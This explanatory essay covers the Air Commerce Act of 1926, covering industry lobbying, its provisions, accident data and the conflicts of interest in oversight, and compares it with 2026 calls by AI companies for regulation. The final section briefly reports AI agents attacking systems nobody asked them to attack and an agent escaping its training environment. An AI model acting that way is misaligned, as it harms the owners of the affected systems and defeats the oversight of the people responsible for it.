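# The Air Commerce Act of 1926 as a precedent for AI companies that ask to be regulated

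## Why did the aviation industry ask for federal regulation?

The Air Commerce Act, which President Calvin Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926, was the first United States federal law to regulate civil flying. It made the Secretary of Commerce, then Herbert Hoover, responsible for both promoting and policing civil aviation. Hoover's department set up an Aeronautics Branch to license pilots, certify aircraft and mark out air routes. In the standard account, aviation firms wanted this regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the present regulator, writes in its own history that Coolidge signed the act "at the urging of aviation industry leaders". Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now also ask for binding rules on themselves, so it matters how accurate that account is and what the aviation firms hoped to gain.

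### Flying before 1926

After the First World War, the US Army had far more aircraft than it could use and sold the surplus to the public. About 3,300 Curtiss "Jenny" trainers, slow two-seat biplanes of wood and cloth, were available in 1919, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Romance of the Air* (2021) gives $50 as the lowest price for a surplus aircraft. Sports Illustrated's *In the 20s Stunt Flyers Had a High Old Time* (1977) gives $100, and reports that a pilot could charge $5, a workman's daily wage, for a ride of a few minutes. Twenty such fares could cover the price of the aircraft. Some 500 to 600 young pilots became barnstormers, or "gypsy" flyers, who went from town to town, performed stunts over a farmer's field and then sold rides to the crowd.

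Federal law did not require pilots to be licensed or aircraft to be inspected. In *Aviation, Herbert Hoover and His "American Plan"*, Randy Johnson (2001) recounts that an aviator broke no law in 1922 when he swooped low over the crowd while President Harding was dedicating the Lincoln Memorial. McMillan Johnson (2011), in *Taking Off*, describes pilots who navigated by road maps and railway tracks because they had no marked routes, no radio and, in most places, no airports. Aviation companies in the ordinary sense were few and weak. Boeing built aircraft in a barn with fewer than a dozen staff, and the early passenger lines survived only if they won government contracts to carry mail abroad. The Post Office flew domestic mail itself.

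Barnstormers crashed often. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 179 barnstorming accidents in 1923, with 85 deaths and 126 injuries. The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, an industry association, reported that 1,200 civilian aircraft flew in 1922 and that established companies operated half of them. According to TIME's *Dangerous Gypsies*, the Chamber attributed 12 accidents and 7 injuries to those companies, and 122 accidents and 100 injuries to the barnstormers, or "gypsies". If the barnstormers flew the other half of the fleet, their aircraft had accidents about ten times as often, though this comparison doesn't account for hours or miles flown.

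Some accounts also blame barnstormers for 66 percent of fatal accidents in 1924 and attribute the figure to the *Aircraft Year Book*. The HathiTrust digital library's catalogue lists the same Chamber as the yearbook's issuer from 1922 on. So the established firms' association published these numbers, and it had an interest in who was blamed. Its 1922 report also pleaded for Congress to act. The numbers may still be accurate, and the towns that began to ban flying circuses in the mid-1920s did not need the Chamber's statistics to do so.

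### What firms stood to gain

Five reasons a firm might want its own industry regulated appear in the aviation politics of the 1920s, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

The reason people discussed most at the time was customers' trust. Passengers could not tell a sound aircraft from an unsound one, so careful operators could not easily charge more for their care, and every barnstormer's crash scared customers away from all operators. Hoover told the San Francisco Chamber of Commerce in 1926 that only rigorous inspection and competent personnel could establish public confidence. McMillan Johnson writes that manufacturers hoped certificates of airworthiness (official findings that an aircraft is fit to fly) would weed out unsafe designs and reassure buyers about the rest.

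The industry's advocates sometimes overstated the safety case for federal regulation. In August 1922, Samuel Bradley of the Aeronautical Chamber sent Hoover's department a list of 18 accidents since the end of May and contrasted it with the government airmail, which was federally inspected and had gone twelve months without a death. But that was a good year for the airmail. In 1920, according to McMillan Johnson, a sixth of its pilots had died on the job.

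Carriers also wanted federal law to displace state law on aviation, which lawyers call preemption, so that they would face one national rule instead of many state rules. An aircraft crosses state lines within hours, and a company that had to satisfy a different licensing office in each state would struggle to run a route. In 1921 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal research body, warned that without a federal law the states would pass "independent and generally conflicting legislation". States and cities had been regulating aircraft since 1908, as Seyer (2014) points out in *Regulating a Global Technology within the American Federalist System*. But most states were slow to act, and the conflicting rules that carriers feared in the early 1920s were largely still to come.

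Early aviation lacked both liability insurance and settled law, and the two problems were linked. The archivist Charles Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, lists the lack of liability insurance among the main handicaps of the young airlines. Between 1919 and 1921 some insurers paid out twice what they took in premiums, and most withdrew from the business. Underwriters could hardly price the risk when anyone was allowed to fly any aircraft. Property law was also unsettled. Landowners could argue that they owned the air above their fields, and some opponents of the eventual bill argued that it took this property from them. Hoover wanted a body of law for aviation comparable to the one that merchant shipping already had.

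The industry's clearest economic motive was to get public money for infrastructure. Night flying needed beacons, emergency landing fields and weather reports along the whole route. William MacCracken, the Chicago lawyer who became the first head of civil aviation at the Department of Commerce, explained that no company would pay for them because they were expensive and "would be equally available to competitors". Hoover used the same argument to distinguish aviation from the railways. A railway owns its track and can keep rivals off it, whereas an airway is open to everyone, like the shipping lanes that the government had been lighting and charting for more than a century. Hoover denied that this was a direct subsidy. Randy Johnson calls it an indirect one, which seems fair.

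The industry's requests for safety were hard to tell apart from its requests for money. When Hoover asked the industry in 1921 for a survey of the hazards of unregulated flight, the resulting report named six requirements for safe flying, including a nationwide weather forecast and a nationwide chart of air routes.

The remaining possible motive is the removal of cheaper rivals. A manufacturer trying to sell a new aircraft in 1922 was competing with a Jenny at $100 or less, and inspection would be hardest on old, poorly maintained planes. This is why people suspect regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated firms rather than the public. Representative John Nelson of Wisconsin voiced a similar suspicion at the time, charging that an "aircraft trust" was behind Hoover's efforts.

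The evidence that the industry sought regulation to eliminate barnstormers is circumstantial. The Chamber's accident figures implicated barnstormers, MacCracken spoke of the need to "ride herd" on them, and later safety rules made it nearly impossible to keep a war-surplus Jenny legal. But Downs notes that the supply of surplus aircraft was already shrinking before the Act passed, so manufacturers had less need for regulation to remove them from the market. Barnstormers also sold thrills and hardly competed with airmail carriers. The barnstormers' disappearance does not prove regulatory capture, because a rule that grounds dangerous aircraft can serve both the public and the makers of new ones.

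A better candidate came four years later with the Watres Act of 1930, which gave the Postmaster General broad control over airmail contracts. (Some web pages wrongly name Laurence Watres, the namesake of the 1930 law, as the sponsor of the 1926 Act.) MacCracken, by then back in private practice, chaired meetings between the Postmaster General and the large airlines, and most of the contracts went to three companies. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr.*, the affair ended in a Senate investigation and the cancellation of every airmail contract in 1934.

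### Who "the industry" was

Later writers repeat Hoover's remark that aviation was "the only industry that favors having itself regulated by the Government". He made it in a letter to Representative Frederick Hicks of New York on 30 December 1921. Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, examined the letter and found that Hicks was preparing a speech to the Aero Club and had asked for a comment. Hoover sent three sentences, probably off the cuff. Lee calls the remark hyperbole because Hoover certainly knew of other industries that wanted regulation.

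Downs also finds it "not quite accurate", and his account of the aviation lobby raises a different doubt, about whether there was a single industry that could favour regulation. He describes manufacturers who distrusted one another and were desperate for a share of a tiny market, and a lobby that often could not agree on common action.

Some people in the industry are on record as asking for federal regulation. In June 1921 Lester Gardner, who published an aviation journal, wrote to Hoover on behalf of several associations to request a meeting. Hoover first referred him to Congress, then told the Aero Club of America that those interested in civil aviation should form an association to promote their views. On 18 July he met jointly with the Aero Club, the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, the National Aircraft Underwriters Association and the Society of Automotive Engineers. That same summer,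 more than fifty executives of airlines and aircraft and engine makers, along with pilots, petitioned the President for federal leadership. Bradley, Clement Keys of the Curtiss aircraft company and Howard Coffin of the Hudson Motor Car Company pressed for a civil aviation branch within the Department of Commerce.

The groups that wanted federal regulation had overlapping but different aims. Manufacturers wanted certificates that would help sell aircraft. Airlines wanted uniform licensing and a national network of airways, and the mail contractors who entered the business after 1925 wanted guaranteed revenue above all. Insurers presumably wanted a risk they could measure. The American Bar Association's committee on air law, chaired by MacCracken, sought a federal statute. The War and Navy Departments also backed federal regulation, since civil factories and pilots would be a reserve in wartime.

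The industry did not ask for regulation entirely on its own initiative. Hoover, who believed in governing through trade associations, helped create this coalition. He told its members to organise, commissioned their accident survey and encouraged them to draft the bill. The organised, better-capitalised part of the industry asked for rules that would fall mainly on itinerant pilots. These pilots made up a large share of the people then earning a living by flying, but none of the four bodies at the July meeting represented them.

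### From the first bill to the compromise of 1926

Congress still took nearly five years to pass a law. Senator James Wadsworth and Representative Hicks sponsored the associations' bill, which went to Congress in December 1921. It failed because it covered flights within a single state as well as flights between states. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and defenders of states' rights refused to accept a federal licence for a pilot who never left his own state. MacCracken and a congressional draftsman wrote another bill in 1922 for Representative Samuel Winslow. It met the same objection and did not leave committee until January 1925. Only weeks remained in the session, and the bill did not pass.

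In *Bonfires to Beacons* (1978), a central study of the Act, the historian Nick Komons attributes the delay to the lack of any public demand. Only the industry pressed for regulation, and it was too small to move Congress.

The railways complained that the Post Office's aircraft were taking some of their mail revenue at the taxpayer's expense. Representative Clyde Kelly, whom the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)* describes as a friend of railway interests, sponsored a bill to hand the airmail routes to private contractors. Coolidge signed the Kelly Act in February 1925. It promised contractors 80 percent of the airmail revenue and attracted serious investors to aviation for the first time. But it had no safety provisions, so private companies would soon carry the United States mail unsupervised. Downs thinks some kind of federal regulation was inevitable from then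 on.

A dispute over military aviation gave the final impetus for federal regulation. In September 1925 the Navy airship *Shenandoah* crashed, killing fourteen men, and Billy Mitchell, an Army airman who wanted an independent air force, publicly accused the War and Navy Departments of criminal negligence. His allies favoured a single department for civil and military aviation, and a House committee under Florian Lampert looked likely to recommend something similar. Coolidge opposed the idea and appointed a board under Dwight Morrow, a banker and his college friend. The board heard 99 witnesses in a few weeks and reported in December, a fortnight before Lampert's committee. It advised separating civil from military aviation and putting the civil side under the Department of Commerce, much as Hoover had proposed.

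Downs gives the fullest short account of these months. Its outline agrees with the other accounts, but some of its details are wrong. Downs says Wilbur Wright testified before the Board in 1925, but Wilbur died in 1912, so the witness was presumably his brother Orville. He also dates the Board's first meeting to 27 September, although Randy Johnson says Hoover testified on the 23rd.

Two members of the Board then took its advice to Congress. Senator Hiram Bingham's short bill covered only interstate and international flights and passed the Senate in December 1925. Representative James Parker's version, much of which MacCracken wrote, also covered airports and flights within a state, and it added criminal penalties. George Huddleston of Alabama protested that the bill would make Hoover, already master of the radio and the waters, "lord of the air". The House passed the bill easily on 12 April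 1926.

The negotiators turned to NACA for help reconciling the two texts. A NACA subcommittee compared aviation to shipping. The federal government supplies a harbour's lights and buoys while cities build the docks, so the subcommittee argued that the federal government should supply the airways and leave airports to local government. It also saw no need for federal control of flights within a state. The negotiators took nearly all of this advice. Federal licensing would apply only to interstate and international flying, but everyone who used the airways would have to obey federal traffic rules. The negotiators also replaced criminal penalties with stronger civil ones. Both houses agreed to the compromise on 13 May. On paper, the carriers who had wanted one rule for the whole country got less than the 1921 bill had offered them, though Downs adds that the states never used the powers the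 compromise left them.

### Whom historians credit

Komons writes that the pressure for a law came from the industry, but that its enactment in 1926 "was due in large measure to the political skills of Calvin Coolidge". Lee gives more weight to Hoover, who prompted the firms to work out answers through their associations and then had government help carry them out. If Lee is right, the industry's request was partly Hoover's work. MacCracken, who held no federal office at the time, drafted and lobbied for the successive bills, and Downs credits him with making the final law stronger than its sponsors in Congress had envisaged.

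Seyer argues that American policy adopted the principles of a 1919 international convention that set common rules for air navigation. The United States had stayed out because of the convention's ties to the League of Nations, but American aircraft flew into Canada, and those flights required matching rules. Seyer calls this "techno-regulatory peer pressure", meaning that a government adjusts its regulations to another's so that a technology can cross the border between them. On this view, the United States would probably have needed some federal air law whatever its manufacturers wanted, and their lobbying had more effect on the law's timing and generosity than on whether it was passed.

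## What did the Act require, and did it make flying safer and more trusted?

The compromise of 1926 produced a short law, officially titled an act "to encourage and regulate the use of aircraft in commerce". Encouragement comes first in the text as well. Section 2 of Congress's *Air Commerce Act of 1926* required the Secretary of Commerce to "foster air commerce" by encouraging airports and airways, advising on weather services, studying the prospects of the aviation business and supporting research into navigation aids. Section 2(e) added a duty "to investigate, record, and make public the causes of accidents". Publishing those causes was therefore one of the ways he was meant to promote aviation, and officials later cited the goal of promoting aviation when they kept accident reports secret.

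### The regulatory powers

Section 3 required the Secretary to register aircraft, rate their airworthiness, examine pilots and mechanics, and set air traffic rules, including safe altitudes. He could refuse, suspend or revoke a certificate. Anyone who lost a certificate could demand a public hearing, and the decision became invalid if the Secretary missed the hearing deadlines.

Section 3(b) allowed a federal airworthiness rating to rest on an examination by the manufacturer's own staff. The Secretary could demand full details of a new aircraft's design and materials. He could also accept, "in whole or in part", reports from qualified people employed by the manufacturer or owner. He had to be satisfied with their qualifications, and he didn't have to use them.

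Section 5 authorised federal spending on airways but not on airports, as the negotiators had agreed. It also barred the Secretary from granting anyone an exclusive right to use an airway. The Act did not let him set fares or limit the number of airlines.

Section 11 set a civil penalty of $500 for each violation, which the Secretary could reduce or cancel. If the owner or the pilot in command was at fault, the penalty became a claim against the aircraft, and officials could seize it. An airline could absorb a $500 penalty, but it was more than a barnstormer's surplus Jenny was worth. The Act reserved prison sentences for people who forged certificates or interfered with navigation lights.

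A contractor who flew mail from Illinois to Missouri was engaged in interstate air commerce, so he had to register his aircraft. Once registered, the aircraft could not fly without an aircraft certificate, and its pilot and mechanics needed airman certificates. A barnstormer who sold rides in Kansas and never left the state could fly an unregistered aircraft and needed neither certificate. He still had to obey the traffic rules, which covered "any aircraft".

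The barnstormer did have to register his aircraft if he flew to Missouri to sell rides there, even if he carried no passengers on the way. The Act's definition of air commerce included flying an aircraft "from one place to another for operation in the conduct of a business". The exemption for flights within a state was therefore of little use to a pilot who toured several states.

### The Aeronautics Branch under MacCracken

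MacCracken took office in August 1926. Hoover wanted existing bureaus to do as much of the work as possible. As a result, according to the FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator*, only two of the Aeronautics Branch's five main units formally belonged to it. The Bureau of Lighthouses housed the airways division, the Bureau of Standards did the research, and the Coast and Geodetic Survey drew the maps.

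The industry helped shape the detailed rules. The Branch held many conferences with pilots, operators and manufacturers, as well as with the Army, the Navy and the Post Office. *The Road to Regulation* (Neal, 2002) lists the coverage in the trade journal *Aviation*, which reported proposed rules in September 1926, a modified version in October and the final text in January, after the rules had taken effect on 31 December.

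The regulations under the Act filled 45 pages (Parks 2011, *The first regulations*). A private pilot needed ten hours of solo flying and had to perform a series of figure-eight turns and accurate landings. Owners had to have their aircraft checked every 24 hours and examined more thoroughly after each 100 hours, and federal officers could inspect a licensed aircraft at any time. Aircraft flown purely for pleasure needed no licence, even between states.

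On 7 December 1926 the Branch carried out its first airworthiness inspection, on a Stinson-Detroiter cabin plane, and switched on its first beacon, near Moline, Illinois. It approved its first aircraft type, the Buhl Airster biplane, in March 1927, and had approved nine types by the end of June and 287 by January 1930. MacCracken received the first pilot's licence after Orville Wright declined it and Charles Lindbergh said that MacCracken deserved the honour.

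The change was gradual for people already in the business. The FAA records that the Branch extended its deadline for applications from 1 March to 1 May 1927 and let applicants keep flying until July while they waited. The Branch was small at first. It acquired three aircraft for inspections in April 1927, and in 1929 it had five specialists to advise the whole country on airports.

### The accident record

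*Aviation Facts and Figures, 1945* (1945) has the most complete series of figures. Its publisher, the Aircraft Industries Association of America, represented manufacturers but took its civil accident data from the government. The table gives selected years. A plane-mile is one mile flown by one aircraft, however many people are aboard.

| Year | Fatal airline accidents | Airline deaths | Million plane-miles per fatal airline accident | Airline deaths per million plane-miles | Personal flying deaths per million plane-miles |
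|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 4 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.87 | 4.8 |
| 1928 | 11 | 23 | 0.9 | 2.21 | 6.0 |
| 1930 | 9 | 33 | 3.6 | 1.03 | 4.6 |
| 1932 | 16 | 36 | 2.9 | 0.79 | 4.1 |
| 1934 | 8 | 29 | 5.1 | 0.71 | 4.2 |
| 1936 | 8 | 61 | 8.0 | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| 1938 | 5 | 35 | 13.9 | 0.50 | 2.1 |

Airlines flew almost ten times as many miles per fatal accident in 1938 as in 1927. Deaths per mile fell much less, by a little over 40 percent, because airliners grew. A fatal crash killed seven people on average in 1938, compared with one or two in 1927. In 1936, deaths per mile were higher than in 1927. The choice of starting year makes a large difference, partly because the 1927 figures rest on only four accidents. From 1928 to 1938, deaths per mile fell by more than three-quarters.

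A passenger would care more about deaths per passenger-mile, which accounts for the number of people on each flight. On that measure, TIME's *Science* shows no lasting progress for most of the 1930s. Airlines flew 22 million passenger-miles per passenger death in 1933, 10 million in 1936 and 22 million again in 1938. The figure jumped to 82 million in 1939, a year after Congress replaced the Air Commerce Act.

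People did fly more. The association's figures imply that airlines flew under 6 million miles in 1927 and about 70 million in 1938. By then the country had 250 passenger flights a day, according to Salem Press's *Historical Encyclopedia of American Business*. Traffic growth is weak evidence of trust, since flights also became faster and more frequent. Insurers' terms are better evidence, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. Most aviation underwriters abandoned the business in the early 1920s. By 1945, the Aircraft Industries Association reports, life insurers generally didn't restrict scheduled airline travel, though many still excluded personal flying from their standard policies. Insurers had come to trust the airlines, but the change can't be dated to the years of the Act.

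### How much of this was due to the Act?

These figures can't show how safe civil flying was before the Act. They begin in 1927, when licensing was already under way, and the Aeronautical Chamber's earlier accident counts did not include miles flown.

Military flying offers a rough comparison, because Army and Navy pilots did not need the Commerce Department's certificates. The association's tables show that the Army's fatal accident rate per flying hour fell by about 70 percent between 1921 and 1926, before the Act could have had any effect, and by a further 63 percent between 1926 and 1938. Navy pilots flew about three times as many hours per death in 1937 as in 1926, though 1938 was a much worse year. Military flying differs from airline work in many ways, and the armed services had their own discipline and inspections. But military flying was getting safer without civil licensing, so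 the Act can't explain all of the improvement in the airlines' record.

McMillan Johnson describes the shift in these years from fabric-covered biplanes to metal monoplanes with enclosed cockpits, and the arrival of instrument flying and wing de-icing. Federal airworthiness rules may have sped up the retirement of older types, but manufacturers also had commercial reasons to build faster and larger aircraft.

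Lindbergh flew from New York to Paris in May 1927, less than five months after the first regulations took effect, so it is hard to separate the flight's effect on public enthusiasm from that of the regulations. The Department issued 545 student pilot certificates in 1927 and 20,400 in 1929. Part of that increase came from licensing people who were already learning to fly. But a licensing rule does not by itself make thousands of people want to become pilots, and Lindbergh's fame is a more likely reason for the boom.

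Airmail payments under the Kelly Act of 1925 and its successors kept the airlines in business. McMillan Johnson notes that airlines could not make a profit from passengers alone. Without the payments, there would have been far fewer airline flights to regulate.

Lighted airways are different because the Air Commerce Act itself provided for them. The network grew from 2,041 miles in 1926 to 12,448 in 1929 and 23,723 in 1938, and the number of radio-range stations, which guided pilots by sound signals, rose from 9 in 1929 to 215. Any lives the beacons and radio saved count in the Act's favour, but they resulted from public spending and are little evidence of the value of licences and inspections. The National Aeronautic Association gave the Branch its Collier Trophy for 1928, and the citation, which Parks reproduces, listed the airways first and the licensing of pilots and planes second.

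The comparison between airlines and personal flying is weak evidence that regulation made flying safer. Personal flying, which had lighter rules, stayed above four deaths per million miles until 1934, while the airlines' rate fell by two-thirds from its 1928 peak. But the airlines also had better aircraft and more experienced pilots, and they got most of the benefit of the airways. McMillan Johnson credits the combination of federal airmail payments, safety rules and public works with creating the modern air network, a claim that is easier to defend than any about licensing alone.

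### Promoting and policing

Komons thought that giving one agency both jobs created "a potential and permanent source of conflict". Randy Johnson's *The "Rock"* (2000) quotes that judgement and shows how soon the conflict appeared. MacCracken at first released detailed accident reports, as section 2(e) seemed to require. After pilots, manufacturers and operators protested, the Branch stopped naming the causes of individual crashes and instead published statistics twice a year, showing the percentages it attributed to pilot error, weather and other causes.

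Senator Sam Bratton of New Mexico challenged the practice after an airliner crashed in his state in September 1929. The Secretary of Commerce, by then Robert Lamont, offered to tell him the cause only in confidence. Lamont later admitted to a Senate committee that his department had told the airline the cause, and senators asked why it could not also tell the families of the dead.

In January 1930 a Central Air Lines plane crashed near Kansas City, and company employees destroyed the wreckage that night with permission from a Commerce Department inspection supervisor. The supervisor, who apparently saw promoting aviation as part of his job, explained to the press, "We are trying to sell aviation to the public".

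The case for secrecy was better than that remark suggests. The Branch could not compel witnesses, so it relied on people who talked freely because their words would not appear in court. Senator Bingham told of a crash that inspectors could not explain until a friend of the dead pilot confided that both men had been drinking. MacCracken, by then a lawyer for airlines, argued that investigators would hesitate to blame a dead man if they had to defend their findings in public. In February 1930 the Attorney General advised that the statistics were in "substantial compliance" with the Act. The Senate still voted 42 to 23 in May to demand the causes of every accident since 1926.

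On 31 March 1931, a Fokker airliner of Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) lost a wing over Kansas and crashed, killing all eight people aboard, including Knute Rockne, Notre Dame's football coach and a national celebrity. Under pressure from the press, the Branch announced three days later that ice had probably broken a propeller. Investigators then found the propeller intact in the ground, and on 8 April the Branch blamed ice that had disabled the pilot's instruments. *Divided by Design* (Woolard 2026) gives another cause, that moisture had weakened the glue in the wooden wing. Publishing its findings exposed the Branch's first answer to correction, though it did not guarantee a correct one.

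Congress settled the matter in June 1934 with *An Act To amend the Air Commerce Act of 1926* (1934), which gave the Department power to summon witnesses and hold public hearings. It required the Secretary to publish the probable cause of any accident that killed or seriously injured someone, and it barred the use of these reports in lawsuits. The amendment addressed much of the industry's concern about liability while keeping the public informed.

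The Department still had its other conflict of interest, because it investigated crashes that its own work might have caused. In May 1935 a TWA airliner ran low on fuel in fog over Missouri and crashed while its pilot was looking for an emergency field. The crash killed five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. TIME's *Transport* (1935) reports that the Department heard 59 witnesses, blamed the weather and faulty forecasts by both government and company meteorologists, and found TWA guilty of five violations of federal rules. The maximum fine was $2,500, and according to TIME it would be the first such fine against an American airline.

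TWA's president, Jack Frye, replied that the Department's own observer had caused the crash by reporting clear air below 7,000 feet when the fog reached almost to the ground. The Department had not hidden the faulty weather reports, but it was judging its own staff alongside an airline it regulated, and neither TWA nor the public could turn to an independent body. Woolard argues that this arrangement gave the agency a constant reason to blame pilots and machines before its own rules. She adds that the prominent accidents of the mid-1930s increased public doubt about the Department's oversight.

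### Control of routes and fares, 1938 to 1978

The system that replaced the Air Commerce Act regulated much more than safety. The *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938* included a title on the "economic regulation" of air carriers and created an independent Civil Aeronautics Authority, with an Air Safety Board to investigate accidents. In 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt split this work between two agencies. The Civil Aeronautics Administration, within the Commerce Department, ran the airways and issued licences, while the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled routes and fares, wrote safety rules and investigated accidents. Woolard points out that the Board now had to judge whether its own safety rules had been adequate.

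An airline now needed the government to agree that the public required its service, while carriers already in business received their certificates almost automatically. Critics of the Board often say that it admitted no new trunk airline (a carrier on the main long-distance routes) in the next forty years, though it did license smaller regional carriers. The Board could reject a safe and solvent newcomer because existing airlines already served a route. That power protected established firms from competition, and it is a much clearer case of regulatory capture than anything in the 1926 Act.

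Under the earlier law, the Commerce Department never had the power to keep out new airlines to limit competition. When Congress introduced airline certificates in 1934, it forbade the Secretary to refuse one for any reason except failure to meet safety standards. The barrier to new airlines came from a later decision to manage competition and was not an inevitable result of safety licensing. Congress reversed that decision in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which phased out federal control of routes and fares but left safety regulation in place.

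### The Grand Canyon collision and the FAA

The safety system had changed twenty years earlier. On 30 June 1956 a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Woolard treats the collision as the culmination of decades of divided and reactive oversight. Congress responded with the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which created the Federal Aviation Agency and gave it the power both to control air traffic and to write safety rules.

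The Civil Aeronautics Board investigated accidents until 1967, when a new National Transportation Safety Board took over. That year the Federal Aviation Agency also became the Federal Aviation Administration, within a new Department of Transportation. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the safety board became fully independent of the department only after Congress passed another law in 1974. That was nearly half a century after Congress first made a single agency responsible for promoting aviation, regulating it and investigating its crashes.

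## Who uses the aviation precedent for AI, and what are AI companies asking for?

Some writers on AI cite the Air Commerce Act as a case of an industry that supported its own regulation, though explicit citations seem to be rare. More often, writers invoke the FAA as an agency that can keep unsafe aircraft out of service. The 1926 Act is evidence about why firms ask for rules and whether a legislature can act before a disaster. The FAA is a model of what a regulator might do, and a person could want a similar agency for AI regardless of who lobbied Congress in 1926.

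### The 1926 Act as a case for early audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite the Act in *Frontier AI Auditing* as a case in which industry leaders championed mandatory certification. They contrast it with drug laws that followed mass deaths, which supports their view that independent audits of AI companies should not have to wait for a catastrophe.

Brundage and colleagues want these audits for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Auditors would see confidential material, including a model's internals and the company's governance records, and could interview staff. They would check whether the company's claims about safety and security are true. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They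 also think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework".

They grade audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and is their baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to move soon to the next level, where auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can do such an audit yet.

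Part of the reasoning is commercial, and Hoover would have recognised it. Users, investors and insurers can't verify a developer's safeguards themselves, so Brundage and colleagues expect wide adoption of AI to depend on trust in credible outside experts. An industry that wanted mandatory certification is a useful example for them because it suggests that audits can serve companies as well as the public. Several of the authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems and could gain customers from such a regime.

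The history fits their argument only in part. Congress acted before airlines carried many passengers, but barnstormers' crashes had already killed many people, and the law passed only after the loss of the *Shenandoah*. The Act let manufacturers' own staff examine aircraft, which is close to the practice that Brundage and colleagues want to end. Federal certification was legally required for interstate commercial flying, whereas their eight recommended next steps would spread audits mainly through insurance and government purchasing.

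### The FAA as a model for testing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the FAA comparison in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He first explains why he had not asked for binding rules earlier. In 2023 and 2024 he could not tell what form the dangers would take, and he thought an early law might impose pointless requirements and miss the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents.

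He thinks the evidence has since changed, above all because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He now compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated, so he concludes that AI needs a regulator modelled on agencies like the FAA.

Amodei's proposal would apply to any model above a threshold of computing power. A qualified third party would have to test the model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release, and Amodei also wants unsafe releases reversed. The government could use this power only for those four dangers, and he asks for protection against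 political favouritism. The tester could be a government agency, as in aviation, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to guard their models against theft and report safety incidents promptly.

When Amodei makes this comparison, he doesn't mention the 1926 Act or the aviation firms that lobbied for it. His argument depends on how much harm AI and aircraft can do, so it would be just as strong if every aviation company had fought regulation. He also writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and might then need stricter controls.

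### From testing models to slowing development

Amodei asked for more in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

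Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He said this would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei cited banking as the precedent for embedding evaluators, since bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

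On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the strictest provisions would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block the training of a model. In June, Amodei had asked only for government power over a model's release.

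Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version of the wait that Amodei wants in law. It lasts 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, drawing on Reuters, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposes. The company also delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. A company that waits alone may fall behind rivals that don't, which is a reason to want a law that binds everyone. Amodei argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

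### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have asked for

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing the most powerful AI models. OpenAI's more recent requests have centred on shared standards. In September 2026, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards, along with common measurements and incident reporting.

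Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published another OpenAI memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold.

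OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman don't say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies obeyed the limits, or what would happen to a company that broke them. To explain why the limits should be shared, OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

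The statements from Google DeepMind and Microsoft were more general, and neither commits the company to a particular rule. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told an interviewer that "there is no path forward without regulation". Of the four companies' recent statements, only Anthropic's includes a regulator that could refuse a release or stop a training run.

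### State laws and preemption

AI companies have disagreed most openly over state laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The following year Anthropic supported a narrower California law, SB 53, which requires transparency.

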